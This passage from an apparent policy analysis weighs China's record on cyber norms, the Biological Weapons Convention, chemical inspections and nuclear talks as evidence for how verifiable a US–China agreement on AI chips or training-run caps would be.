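The 2015 promise did not cover the cyber operations that the commission cited in 2026, because their aim was not commercial. A group called Volt Typhoon broke into the computers of American utilities and transport systems, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a war. American agencies said in 2024 that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years, which suggests that victims may not notice a breach promptly. China had also endorsed a United Nations norm in 2015 against deliberately damaging critical infrastructure, but it is debatable whether hackers break that norm by waiting inside a network without damaging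 it.

### Biological weapons and the cost of having no inspectors

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The State Department judged in its compliance reports of the early 2020s that China had run an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China violated the convention for several years after joining.

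The department was much less certain about the present, saying it lacked enough information to determine whether China had eliminated the old programme. It was also concerned that research on toxins at Chinese military medical institutes could be used for weapons as well as medicine. It concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, but did not conclude that China still had one. China says it has always complied.

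American analysts had to rely on intelligence, scientific publications and members' annual declarations, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and they could not demand to see a laboratory. The United States was partly responsible for this. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have allowed laboratory visits, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American commercial and defence secrets at risk.

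The case therefore supports the feasibility argument better than the distrust argument. More than 30 years after the old programme may have ended, the US government still could not determine whether it had. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons could create the same lasting uncertainty.

China has admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention hundreds of times, including to privately owned chemical plants. These inspections have not settled everything, and the State Department still worries about some Chinese research on chemicals that could incapacitate people. But they show that Beijing will open industrial sites to foreigners under a treaty that applies to everyone. China has not shown that it would make the far greater concession of admitting American officials to its most advanced data centres.

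### The nuclear talks China will not join

According to Gertz, the commission also reported that China was expanding its nuclear forces faster than any other country while rejecting arms talks. It took this as a sign that Beijing sees the expansion as a key part of its competition with the United States.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, loosely commits it to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. China declined to join American–Russian talks in 2020, held one round of arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, and suspended the consultations the following July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington can fairly call that a failure to negotiate, but China has not secretly exceeded a limit on its warheads, because it has never accepted one.

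Americans have nevertheless followed China's nuclear expansion fairly closely. In 2021 independent researchers used commercial satellite images to find large fields of new missile silos in China's western deserts. The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. Silos are easier to find than warheads, and an empty silo looks much like a loaded one, so the warhead estimate is far from exact. Satellite images can also show large data centres, but not what is inside them.

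The refusal may reflect China's position in the race more than its honesty. The United States has several thousand warheads, so a freeze could lock in China's inferiority. Beijing argues that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. The commission believes that China still has significantly less computing power for AI, and a freeze on the number of chips would preserve that gap too. China might be more willing to accept an equal cap on the size of training runs. If negotiators set the cap near what Chinese companies could already manage, American companies would have to stop scaling up first.
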